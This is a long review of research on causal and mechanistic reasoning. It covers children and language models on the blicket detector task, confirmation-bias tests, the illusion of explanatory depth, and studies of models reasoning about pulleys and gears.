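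On average, the children first made the machine light up in under 30 seconds but played for about three minutes, so they evidently wanted more than to see the lights. Of the children who had seen both kinds of machine, 71 percent ran enough tests to identify the rule, compared with 32 percent of the others. Knowing which rules were possible helped children test more effectively. They explored about as much with a disjunctive machine as with a conjunctive one.

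The researchers compared the children with programs that chose their tests by calculation. When all 11 rules were equally likely, the best program needed 3.55 tests on average. This is close to the theoretical minimum of log₂(11) = 3.46, since a test with two possible results yields at most one bit on average. The children tried more combinations than the programs did, yet many still didn't collect enough evidence to determine the rule. They were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, but they made many mistakes.

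By the programs' standard, much of the children's exploration was wasted. About two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and nearly a fifth checked whether the machine would start with nothing on it. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering more possibilities than the 11 rules, for example that order matters or that the machine works only some of the time. Both are reasonable ideas about an unfamiliar machine. But the data don't clearly rule out that children follow a sensible strategy carelessly. Children who had seen both kinds of machine should have had less reason to test the order, but they tested it just as often.

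### The case for association

Psychologists who favour associative explanations have responded to backward blocking by revising the learning rule. In the revised versions, a surprising outcome also changes the strength of absent cues, but in the opposite direction to present ones. If absent cues change at half the rate of present ones, then in the example above, seeing A activate the detector by itself would lower B's strength from 0.42 to 0.33, and seeing A fail would raise it to 0.48. The children's answers moved in the same directions. Backward blocking therefore counts against the original rule but not against association in general.

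The effect of blicket frequency is harder to explain this way. Benton, Kamper and colleagues, in *Don’t throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, defend an associative account but acknowledge that even the revised rule does not predict this effect. One could give B a higher starting strength when blickets are common, but Griffiths and colleagues point out that one would then have to explain how a learner arrives at that strength.

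Another objection concerns the original experiment, in which Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik compared children's answers about B after A had worked alone with their answers after A had failed. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009), in *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences*, note that the difference could arise entirely because A's failure made children more confident that B could start the machine. Showing that A's success makes them *less* confident requires a control pair of objects that start the machine together and never appear alone.

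With this control, McCormack and colleagues found blocking in five- and six-year-olds but not in four-year-olds. The older children showed it equally whether they saw A alone before or after the pair. The researchers also asked whether the machine would have gone off without one of the two objects, a counterfactual question that children cannot answer from general knowledge. Again, only the five- and six-year-olds took the other object into account.

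This weakens the claim that backward blocking appears by the age of three or four. The original Rescorla–Wagner rule still doesn't fit the results, because it predicts that B will be equally strong whether or not A activates the detector on its own. The finding also doesn't prove that four-year-olds merely associate. A child who assumes that five in six objects are blickets should lower their belief in B only from 0.86 to 0.83, a change that yes-or-no questions would hardly detect.

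Benton and colleagues used the better control to test harder versions of the task. The number of associations grows in proportion to the number of objects, but the number of possible sets of blickets doubles with each new object, from 4 with two objects to 16 with four. They suggest that children can reason in both ways and fall back on association when there is too much to keep in mind.

In their first experiment, five- and six-year-olds saw A, B and C start the machine together, and then saw A alone. If A worked, the children were less likely to call B and C blickets than they were to call the objects in the control trials blickets. If A failed, they were no more likely to do so. In the second experiment, the children saw A and B together after seeing all three, and showed no sign of revising their views of C. When A and B failed together, C had to be the blicket, so the children clearly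 failed to draw a conclusion that followed from the evidence. When A and B worked, the lack of revision is weaker evidence of poor reasoning, because belief in C should fall only from 0.57 to 0.50 if half of all objects are blickets.

Benton and colleagues conclude that a simple associative network explains the children's answers better than a Bayesian model does. The margin was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's typical error was 0.15 against the Bayesian model's 0.17 in the first experiment, and 0.13 against 0.16 in the second. The network's advantage came from the control trials. On the trials that called for revising an earlier belief, the two models did equally well in the first experiment, and the Bayesian model did slightly better in the second. The evidence that children's inferences break down under load is stronger than the evidence that they then rely on association.

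Association can also produce choices that look causal. Benton, Rakison and Sobel (2021), in *When correlation equals causation*, showed two- and three-year-olds a red square with a purple diamond inside and a green cylinder with a yellow circle inside. The children then saw a plain red square start a machine and a plain green cylinder fail to start it. When asked which of two new blue triangles would start the machine, they tended to choose the one with a purple diamond. They had never seen the diamond start anything, but it was linked to the red square, which was linked to the machine. A network that learned such chains of association made the same choice.

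In *First Contact*, Choi and Rakison argue that a correct choice of this kind is not enough to show that a child represents a cause. A child who does should respond differently to events that look causal than to events that have the same correlations but do not look causal. They tested this with 51 children aged three to six, who watched objects either touch the machine or stop short of it before it reacted. Overall, the children consistently chose the object indicated by the chain of associations. Younger children learned better when the objects did not touch the machine, and older children learned better when they did, so sensitivity to contact as a sign of causation may develop only gradually.

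Two features of this experiment limit what it can show. Children were scored according to what they remembered, so a child who had mixed up the diamond and the circle got credit for choosing the circle. In the detector task with contact, this raised the number of correct choices from 20 to 29 out of 41. A gap also doesn't rule out causation. A child who has seen a remote control may reasonably think that an object can work a machine from a distance.

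### What the detector can reveal about a learner

A correct answer to a single blicket problem is weak evidence of causal reasoning, because counting or association will often produce it too. More informative tests use pairs of problems in which the associations match but the right answers differ, or ask for an action that the learner has never seen. Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because the learner may have lost track of the objects, expected a different kind of rule, or considered possibilities that the experimenter hadn't thought of. Recording which tests a learner chooses helps distinguish these explanations, as with the children who kept changing the order of the objects.

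Even full success on the task shows only part of what mechanistic knowledge requires. A child who removes A to stop the machine knows *that* A makes a difference, but doesn't need to know *how*. The child is also wrong about what controls the machine, since the experimenter decides when it works. The detector measures whether learners draw reasonable conclusions from the evidence they have, which children can do even when they are being deceived.

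Finally, the test depends on the machine being new to the learner. That is a safe assumption for a four-year-old, but a language model trained on two decades of papers about blickets should be tested on a machine with different names, a different story and, ideally, a rule that the published experiments never used.

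## How do language models do on the blicket detector?

Since 2022, researchers have tested language models on written versions of the blicket detector. A story or text game replaces the box, and after each trial the model reads whether the light is on. GPT-3 often failed with three objects, even when the prompt contained all the results it needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, chooses its own tests and makes no mistakes with five objects, as long as the machine follows one of the two usual rules.

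### GPT-3 and PaLM

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM a written version of what children had seen in their museum study. The prompt described three trials on each of two machines, one striped and one dotted. As in the museum study, the trials either showed that one machine was conjunctive and the other disjunctive or left the rules open. The prompt then described a new machine and gave a full set of results for three new objects, so the models did not have to choose any tests. They had to name the blickets and say which of the two earlier machines the new one resembled.

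When the trials established both rules, GPT-3 picked the right rule each time but named too many blickets. On the disjunctive machine, it named the one real blicket and six other objects, some of which belonged to the other machines. PaLM was fully correct on the conjunctive machine but chose the wrong rule for the disjunctive one. It got everything right only when the prompt also defined the two rules and included two worked answers. With worked answers that did not specify the rules, it named wrong objects on both machines.

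The researchers report one answer per condition, so these results are little more than anecdotes. They also found that the models did not express uncertainty when the evidence fit more than one rule.

### A game with four or eight objects

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), models play a text game in which they choose the tests themselves. The game is set in a room with a machine and four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step, the model puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and reads whether the light is on. It has at most 32 steps but can stop early, and then it must say whether each object is a blicket. A game counts as solved only if all the answers are right.

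The researchers compared the models with two programs. One moved objects at random and guessed. The other, an ideal experimenter, listed every possible combination of blickets and rule (32 with four objects, 512 with eight) and always made the move with the highest expected information gain. The ideal experimenter solved every game.

The language models tested included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They did worse with eight objects than with four, and generally worse on conjunctive machines than on disjunctive ones. GX-Chen and colleagues call this a *disjunctive bias*, a preference for explanations in which any one blicket can activate the machine.

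Conjunctive machines are no harder than disjunctive ones for a good experimenter, because the same test works in reverse. On a disjunctive machine, you can put each object on by itself, and the light comes on for each blicket. On a conjunctive machine, you can start with every object on, then take each one off and put it back in turn, and the light goes out for each blicket. With eight objects this takes at most 24 moves, eight to fill the machine and two to test each object. But someone who only tries single objects on an empty conjunctive machine will never see the light come on.

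DeepSeek-R1 did not run a test of this kind in a game where the light turned on only when objects 5 and 7 were both on the machine. According to its written reasoning, it added objects one by one until object 7 turned the light on, then found that removing 7 turned the light off. It concluded that 7 was the only blicket. These results fit both that conclusion and the true rule. Removing object 5 while leaving the other objects on the machine would have shown which was correct.

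### Bad tests or bad inferences?

A model can fail this game because it runs uninformative tests or because it draws the wrong conclusions from informative ones. The models' tests were poor. GPT-4o narrowed down the possibilities faster than the other language models but much more slowly than the ideal experimenter, and DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3 sometimes did worse than choosing moves at random. In the game with eight objects, the amount of information a model had gathered was the best predictor of its accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Longer answers were associated with slightly lower accuracy.

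To separate trouble choosing tests from trouble drawing inferences, GX-Chen and colleagues gave all the models the same records of other players' tests. One set came from the ideal experimenter, whose tests leave only one possible answer. With these records every model did better on conjunctive machines, which shows that poor tests had been part of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 answered almost perfectly, so its trouble had been mainly with choosing tests. The other models did less well, and GPT-4o still did worse on conjunctive machines than on disjunctive ones, so it had trouble with inferences as well as tests.

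One of GPT-4o's answers illustrates the second kind of trouble. Objects 2 and 5 were the blickets, and the machine needed both. GPT-4o correctly noted that object 5 did nothing alone and that the two objects together turned on the light. But it then falsely wrote that object 2 had turned on the light alone, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. The invented observation is what someone expecting a disjunctive rule would have predicted. However, GX-Chen and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

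### Do models reason like adults?

GX-Chen and colleagues also wrote a text version of an earlier experiment with people. The learner first sees trials that suggest a conjunctive rule, suggest a disjunctive rule, or leave the question open. The learner then sees new objects tested on the same machine. Neither A nor B turns on the light alone, A and C together do, and nobody tries C alone, so a learner who calls A a blicket must expect a conjunctive rule.

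After trials that suggested a conjunctive rule, four-year-olds tended to call A a blicket, while adults and most of the language models tended not to. GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models may have picked up this bias from text written by adults, but the models and adults could also have given similar answers for different reasons.

Their second comparison with children is less convincing. Unlike the children in the museum study, the models tried fewer combinations on disjunctive machines than on conjunctive ones and stopped sooner. The researchers take this as another sign of bias. But testing single objects first gives an answer sooner on a disjunctive machine, and it is sensible to stop once the answer is clear.

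The bias doesn't mean that the models are unable to think of conjunctive rules. GX-Chen and colleagues largely removed it with this procedure:

1. The model writes a list of different hypotheses about the machine as short computer programs. One of them might return "on" only if objects 0 and 7 are both present. If the model repeats a hypothesis, the procedure rejects it.
2. All the hypotheses on the list start out equally likely.
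3. The model chooses a move that should eliminate as many of them as possible.
4. An ordinary program checks each hypothesis against the result and deletes those that were wrong.

The researchers tried lists of 16 to 96 hypotheses in the game with eight objects. With longer lists, the model chose better tests and gave more correct answers, and the gap between conjunctive and disjunctive machines disappeared. The model could evidently produce conjunctive hypotheses but had been giving them too little weight. A separate program does the bookkeeping, as in the procedure Roy and Parbhoo used for causal diagrams, so some of the improvement may come from that program.

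### Adults who run their own tests

In earlier experiments that found adults to be poor at conjunctive rules, participants watched tests that someone else had chosen. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults run their own tests. They recruited 306 people for an online task with four objects, two of which could start a machine. They called these objects "nexioms" to reduce the influence of participants' prior knowledge of blickets.

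A third of the participants chose their own tests. Another third watched the tests of someone in the first group. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead. On the conjunctive machine, 69 percent of the first group identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 percent of the second and 12 percent of the third. The third group may have done worst because the results they saw were not relevant to what they were trying to find out.

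Six language models played the version in which the player chooses the tests. The table shows how often each got both the objects and the rule right:

| | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
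| OpenAI o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 was right in 92 percent of its conjunctive games, and the adults were right in 67 percent. Most of the other models still show a clear disjunctive bias. The bias is especially large in DeepSeek's reasoning model, which never failed on a disjunctive machine. Adults also did worse on conjunctive machines than on disjunctive ones, even when they ran the tests themselves.

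Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally fell short of the "top human" group on conjunctive machines. But they selected this group, six people for each rule, for perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten it. GPT-5 came out ahead in the comparison with all 51 adults, which is more informative. Its lead is somewhat less certain than it appears, because its 24 games consisted of six arrangements of the objects, each played four times with the model's randomness set to zero.

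The researchers also conclude that models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, but their experiment can't show this because the models never played a version in which they only watched. The closest evidence is that the models tested by GX-Chen and colleagues did better on conjunctive machines with the ideal experimenter's tests than with tests chosen by GPT-4o.

In the conjunctive games they solved, GPT-5 ran 10.4 tests on average and the adults ran 11.2. Testing every combination of the four objects would take 15. Four objects allow 26 distinct conjunctive and disjunctive rules, so an ideal experimenter who knew the rule was one of these would need about five tests. GPT-5 and the adults ran about twice that many, but they did not know in advance which rules were possible, which is a good reason to run extra tests.

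### When the rule changes

For the strongest models, the standard machine has become too easy. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the blickets and the rule every time on both conjunctive and disjunctive machines. They therefore built machines that break an assumption behind both rules:

- One machine starts out needing A and B together. After a set number of activations, the rule changes without warning.
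- Another works if A goes on before B, but not if B goes on first.
- A third responds to the right objects only 70 percent of the time.

The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 alone and with two layers of *scaffolding*, software that organizes a model's work. The first layer divides the task into phases: trying single objects, trying combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the conclusion. The second adds monitors, which use the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to watch for signs that something unusual is going on. If the signs are strong enough, the model receives a message, for example that the rule appears to have changed. Overall accuracy was as follows:

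| | Sonnet 4.5 alone | With phases | With phases and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes to "C is enough" | 87% | 77% | 89% |
| Rule changes to "C, D and E together" | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Machine works 70% of the time | 77% | 77% | 73% |
| Order matters | 20% | not tested | 30% |

The scores in the first two rows are hard to interpret because they depend partly on when the model answers. A model automatically gets credit if it answers before the rule changes and automatically fails if it answers immediately afterward, even though its answer then fits everything it has seen. Alderete and colleagues noticed this problem partway through their experiments and began to report separate scores for games in which the model saw the machine work at least once under the new rule. Sonnet 4.5 without scaffolding solved 97.5 percent of these games when C alone was enough. That result is hard to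 reconcile with the paper's opening claim that current AI agents cannot revise their ideas about what kinds of rules are possible.

When the new rule required C, D and E together, Sonnet 4.5 solved 73 percent of the games without the phases or monitors, 94 percent with the phases, and 95 percent with both. In all eight of the errors it made without either, it named all five objects as blickets. All five together do start the machine, but taking off A or B would have shown that neither was necessary. DeepSeek-R1 had also failed to draw this kind of distinction, but it named too few objects.

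The monitors helped mainly by keeping the model from answering too soon. It answered immediately after the change in 28 percent of games with the phases alone, and in 6 percent with the monitors. But the designers had written a monitor for each of the three unusual machines, so the idea that the rule might have changed came from them, and the scaffolding helped the model act on it.

On the unreliable machine, the relevant monitor detected the problem in 77 percent of games, but accuracy did not improve. A pair of objects that works 70 percent of the time fails three times in a row only 2.7 percent of the time, so repeating each failed combination a few times would usually have been enough. On the machine where order matters, all versions of the model did very well in an earlier run, so the poor scores depend heavily on the set-up.

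These results come from one family of models. The researchers all work for the company Amigo AI and repeatedly revised both the scaffolding and the tests during the study. Independent replication would therefore be more valuable for the scaffolding's benefits than for the scores of Sonnet 4.5 alone, which the researchers had no obvious reason to inflate.

### Do models try to prove themselves wrong?

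Poor choice of tests could come from *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this bias in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples such as 8, 10, 12 will keep hearing "yes" and never discover the mistake, which testing 1, 2, 3 would reveal.

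Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models a similar game with a variety of rules. Before each test, the model states its current guess. A test is *compatible* if the numbers fit the guess and *incompatible* if they don't. The measure of confirmation bias is

number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests,

where a lower value means more bias. In Wason's study, people whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. All the language models had ratios below 1. They found the rule in between 6 percent of games (Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning) and 73 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and models with higher ratios tended to do better.

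The researchers then tested nine versions of open models on 192 blicket games with four or eight objects. Besides conjunctive and disjunctive machines, the games included an "exclusive or" machine. With two blickets, it works if exactly one of them is on it. A compatible test is again one where the current guess predicts that the light will come on. Models with higher ratios were generally more successful. QwQ-32B solved 80 percent of the games and Llama 3.3 70B solved 78 percent. These scores are generous because a game counts as solved if any of up to 45 guesses was right.

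Training in step-by-step reasoning did not always help. The version of DeepSeek-R1 built from Llama 3.3 70B solved only 41 percent, about half as many as the original Llama. Yet when Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar compared the same two models, the DeepSeek version was better at working out links from a list of correlations. A model that draws good conclusions from the evidence it is given may still be poor at gathering evidence.

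Jhaveri and colleagues also tried prompting the model to make each test the opposite of the last one in some respect. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode solved 86 percent of blicket games, up from 57 percent, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 1.31. Without reasoning, its ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.33 but its success rate fell from 64 to 56 percent, so running more incompatible tests does not by itself lead to more success.

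One reason is that the ratio doesn't measure how likely a test is to refute the guess. Suppose a machine needs A and C together, and the model guesses that C is enough. Putting C on alone is a compatible test, because the guess predicts that the light will come on. The light stays off, which refutes the guess. A model with a disjunctive bias needs to run this test, yet running it lowers the ratio and so counts as evidence of confirmation bias. Putting B on alone is an incompatible test, because the guess predicts that the light will stay off. It does stay off, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

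Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a compatible test can refute a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess, but they keep Wason's measure because the rules in their study are generally broad. This is reasonable for a rule like "increasing numbers", but not for a conjunctive machine, which responds to fewer combinations than the disjunctive guess predicts.

Models still choose poor tests in more recent studies of other tasks. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), models looked for the best candidate using noisy measurements, and Claude Opus 4.7 used 75 to 86 percent of its measurements on candidates it had already tested. Some repetition makes sense when measurements are noisy, but a simple scripted rule that repeated the right amount found better candidates on average. In every condition, at least 89 percent of the shortfall from the best possible result came from exploring too little,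 and the rest came from choosing badly among the tested candidates. This resembles DeepSeek-R1's problem on the blicket machine.

Even when models have evidence against their beliefs, they can also give it too little weight, a problem that better tests alone would not fix. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise conclusions, found a statistically significant bias of this kind in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

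### What the prompt gives away

The blicket studies differ in how much they tell the model about the possible rules:

- Alderete and colleagues name and define the conjunctive and disjunctive rules before the model starts testing.
- In the experiment by Samiei and colleagues, participants learn about the two rules only after they have finished testing, and then choose between them.
- GX-Chen and colleagues mention only a hidden rule, and they score the model on the blickets alone.
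- Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, deliberately give no hint in a similar task, so the rule could just as well depend on the objects' colours or on how many there are.

Telling the learner that the rule is either conjunctive or disjunctive helps a lot. Five objects can form 32 combinations, counting the empty machine. If each combination could independently turn the light on or leave it off, there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules, and a learner would have to try all 32 combinations to be certain of the right one. Only 57 of these rules are conjunctive or disjunctive, and about six well-chosen tests are enough to tell them apart. A learner who isn't told about the two types has to think of them and decide when to stop looking for others, even though nobody seriously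 considers billions of rules.

Sonnet 4.5's perfect score therefore shows that it can pick the right rule from a short list it was given. GPT-5's score is better evidence that a model can explore well without such a list, although choosing between two named rules at the end is easier than describing the rule from scratch. None of these researchers tested the same recent model both with and without naming the rules. The closest comparison is from 2022, when PaLM succeeded with the two rules defined and failed without them.

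### A causal model or a testing routine?

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, are the newest models in these blicket studies. They may have succeeded by building a causal model of the machine, or by following a routine of trying each object alone, trying combinations, writing down the results and looking up which rule fits.

Text contains many descriptions of such routines, and developers can also train models on blicket problems. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a public collection of training tasks that a program can grade, includes puzzles in which the model reads several trial results and says whether a new combination will turn on the light. It isn't publicly known whether GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 was trained on these puzzles. If either was, that training may not have helped with conjunctive machines, because the dataset behind the puzzles uses only disjunctive rules.

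A player can work out a small machine by trying every combination of objects. Five objects take 31 moves, if each move adds or removes one object and leads to a new combination, although Alderete and colleagues write that their limit of 75 actions is too low for trying them all. Four objects take 15 moves. With two objects, the sequence is no objects, A alone, A and B together, then B alone. Only the game with eight objects, which has 256 combinations and a limit of 32 steps, forces a player to choose tests carefully. Neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 has played it in these studies.

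Following a testing routine can involve causal knowledge. Someone who changes one object at a time is using the difference between observing a system and intervening on it, as the agents trained by Lampinen and colleagues did when they experimented on unfamiliar systems. It is still unclear whether the model gains knowledge of this particular detector that it can use for new purposes, or only a list of which objects to call blickets.

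To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could ask the model, once it has finished testing, how to stop the running machine, as Gopnik and Sobel's group asked children. With two blickets on the machine, removing either one stops it if the rule is conjunctive, but both must be removed if the rule is disjunctive. A model that has learned only which objects to call blickets could not tell which answer applies. A researcher could also give the model a jumbled record of someone else's tests, so that it cannot rely on its own testing routine. DeepSeek-R1 answered almost perfectly from the ideal experimenter's records, which is some evidence that its inferences did not depend on choosing the tests itself.

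Sonnet 4.5's recovery after a rule change is weaker evidence than it seems. The new rule completely replaced the old one, so restarting the routine was the right response with or without a causal model. A better test would change only one part. Suppose the model has worked out that A and B are blickets, and a researcher then says that A has lost its power. B will still start the machine if it is disjunctive, but nothing will if it is conjunctive and still needs both. A model that represents how the machine works can predict the result before running another test.

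## Can models explain how a device works, and use the explanation?

Someone who knows which objects are blickets knows what starts the machine, but not how they start it. Researchers can test knowledge of the mechanism too by using ordinary devices such as bicycles, zips and pulleys. They can ask how the parts work together, then ask what would happen if one part were different. People often find the first question harder than they expected. Language models usually describe devices fluently, so the second question is a better test of what they know.

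### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate their understanding of how things work. They called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep explanations.
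2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, with a causal chain connecting the steps.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower than the first. But ratings fell little or not at all for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and film plots, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the drop.

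Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, discusses regression to the mean as a rival explanation. People who happen to rate themselves very highly tend to give a more average rating the next time, whatever they do in between. But regression to the mean should also have lowered high ratings for facts and procedures.

The drop in ratings may reflect a general loss of confidence, so it is a poor guide to what someone knows about a particular device. In Wilson's first experiment, participants' ratings fell more for devices they had not explained than for those they had. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, likewise found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion.

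Direct tests show that people's knowledge of how a device works can be very limited. In an experiment published in 2006, 81 prospective students, parents and psychology undergraduates at the University of Liverpool tried to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. They had rated their understanding of bicycles at 4.6 out of 7 on average, yet 44 percent made at least one mistake that would have stopped the bicycle from working properly. Most of those who got the chain wrong ran it around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing was not the main problem, since 40 percent also made a mistake when they only had to pick the right picture out of four.

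Only 9 percent of 68 keen cyclists made a mistake when drawing a bicycle, compared with 16 percent of 58 non-experts who could look at a real one while they drew. Most people can evidently work out where the chain goes when they see a bicycle, so they have little need to remember it.

People also rely on experts. According to Wilson, a popular explanation of the illusion is that people fail to distinguish what they know from what others know. For example, almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why. In one experiment, people rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easily available.

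The question "How does this work?" can also cause confusion because it can mean either how to operate a device or what mechanism makes it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker, who wants to know which buttons to press and has no interest in radio waves. People may judge their knowledge of the mechanism by how well they can operate the device.

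Asking a person to explain how a zip works would expose gaps in their understanding. The same request is unlikely to expose gaps in a language model's understanding, because the model was trained on experts' explanations. A good explanation is also weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, because the model could have learned the explanation without learning how to use it.

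### Running a machine in the mind

When people do reason successfully about machines, they often use *mental simulation*, imagining the parts moving and following the motion through the machine. The psychologist Mary Hegarty and others have studied this since the 1980s, often with pulleys. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) summarizes the research as showing that people break a machine's motion into steps and imagine these steps in order.

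Suppose a rope runs from the ceiling down under a pulley attached to a weight, then up to someone's hand. Two stretches of rope hold the weight, so without friction each carries half of it, and the person needs only half the force to lift it. To raise the weight by one metre, both stretches must become a metre shorter, so the person has to pull two metres of rope. The *mechanical advantage* is the distance the person pulls divided by the distance the weight rises, which here is 2.

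Now suppose someone fixes another pulley to the ceiling and runs the loose end of the rope over it, so that the person can pull down instead of up. There are now two pulleys, but still only two stretches of rope hold the weight, so the mechanical advantage is still 2. Counting pulleys is a useful associative substitute for knowing the mechanism, because systems with more pulleys generally have a higher mechanical advantage. But it fails for an intervention as simple as adding this pulley.

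### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff used pulley systems to test GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The models received the diagrams as code in TikZ, a language for drawing figures, rather than as images. The code gave the position of each rope and pulley.

The researchers began with ten systems, two for each mechanical advantage from 1 to 5. They made three versions of each, with different numbers of pulleys that only redirected the rope. They also varied the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness, none of which affects mechanical advantage. This produced 810 diagrams, and each model estimated the mechanical advantage of each diagram five times. The researchers also included parts in the code that were unconnected to the system, and told the models in the prompt to ignore them.

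The models did only slightly better than always giving the same answer, such as 3, which would have been right 20 percent of the time. To see what the models' estimates depended on, Robertson and Wolff calculated how much each feature contributed with the others held constant. In the table, a weight of 0.46 means that the estimate rose by 0.46 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the number of pulleys.

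| | Exactly right | Weight of pulley count | Weight of true mechanical advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4 with vision | 23.1% | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Every model's estimates depended most on the number of pulleys. Only GPT-4o's estimates also rose with the true mechanical advantage after the researchers controlled for the other features. The GPT models' estimates also depended slightly on the number of ropes holding the weight, which can be a better guide than the number of pulleys.

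The models weren't guessing at random. Rope thickness and ceiling height made no measurable difference to their estimates, and pulley size made little. The count that predicted their answers left out the stray pulleys, so the models seem to have identified which parts belonged to the system. They knew which features usually go with a high mechanical advantage, but mostly didn't work out what a particular arrangement would do.

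### Jumbled and connected systems

In their second study, Robertson and Wolff tested whether the models took account of how the parts were connected. They paired each of 30 working systems with a diagram of the same parts in random positions, and asked which system had the greater mechanical advantage. The prompt did not mention that one system couldn't work. The models chose the working system 81 percent of the time on average. Claude 3 Opus did best with 92 percent, and GPT-4o, which had done best at estimating, came last with 71 percent.

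The reasons the models gave for their choices were often false. In one case, GPT-4 chose the right system but gave as its reason that the system had more pulleys and a longer rope. Both systems had three pulleys, and rope length makes no difference. Robertson and Wolff infer that the models had some knowledge of the layout that did not appear in their explanations. That is possible, but the models might instead have relied on a simpler cue in the code, such as ropes whose ends were nowhere near a pulley.

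The third study removed this clue. The non-working system now looked properly connected, but pulling its rope passed no force to the weight. A solver had to trace the rope from the hand to the weight to tell the two systems apart. The study tested only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, because the researchers no longer had access to the same versions of the other two models. GPT-4o was right 55 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46 percent, about what guessing would produce.

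GPT-4o's 55 percent was just high enough to be statistically significant, but its scores when the working system was on the left did not correlate positively with its scores when the working system was on the right. If it had understood some of the systems, it should have done well on those in both positions.

The wording of the question may explain some of the failure. The prompt ended by asking which system would "move the block with LESS force". The intended answer was the system that needs less effort, but the phrase could also describe the one that passes no force to the block. A model that had spotted the fault might therefore have picked the wrong system. Also, no people attempted the task, and it is hard to follow a rope through lines of coordinates without drawing it.

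The studies are good evidence that these models used a shortcut to estimate mechanical advantage, but weaker evidence that they couldn't trace a rope's path at all. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. The third study would be worth repeating with a clearer question and an added one about which single change would make the broken system work.

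### Gears and liquids

A model might do better with a picture than with code. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The 155 tasks, adapted from psychology, each had a single image and covered pulleys, gears, levers, liquids, moving objects and the stability of structures.

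Nine college students outperformed the models in every area. The gap was largest for pulleys, where the students were right almost 90 percent of the time and the models averaged about 50 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the students, because they could skip any question they found ambiguous or too complex to answer in 90 seconds.

Larger models generally did better, but not on gears or liquids, where size explained less than half a percent of the differences in accuracy. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture may not support mental simulation. But they note that pulleys should require simulation too, and the largest models, such as GPT-4o, did particularly well on them. One explanation they offer is that textbooks contain many simple pulley diagrams, so a model can succeed by recognizing the pattern. This fits Robertson and Wolff's finding that GPT-4o relied heavily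 on the number of pulleys.

Gears show why recognizing patterns may not be enough. Two gears that touch turn in opposite directions, so in a row of five, the first and the last turn the same way. A model can store this as a rule about odd and even positions and be right about every row. But suppose a row of three gears is bent into a triangle, so that the third also touches the first. If the first turns clockwise, the rule about touching gears means the second must turn anticlockwise and the third clockwise. The first and third can't turn the same way while touching, so the triangle jams. A model using only the rule about positions would wrongly predict that the gears turn, because that rule ignores the contact between the first and third.

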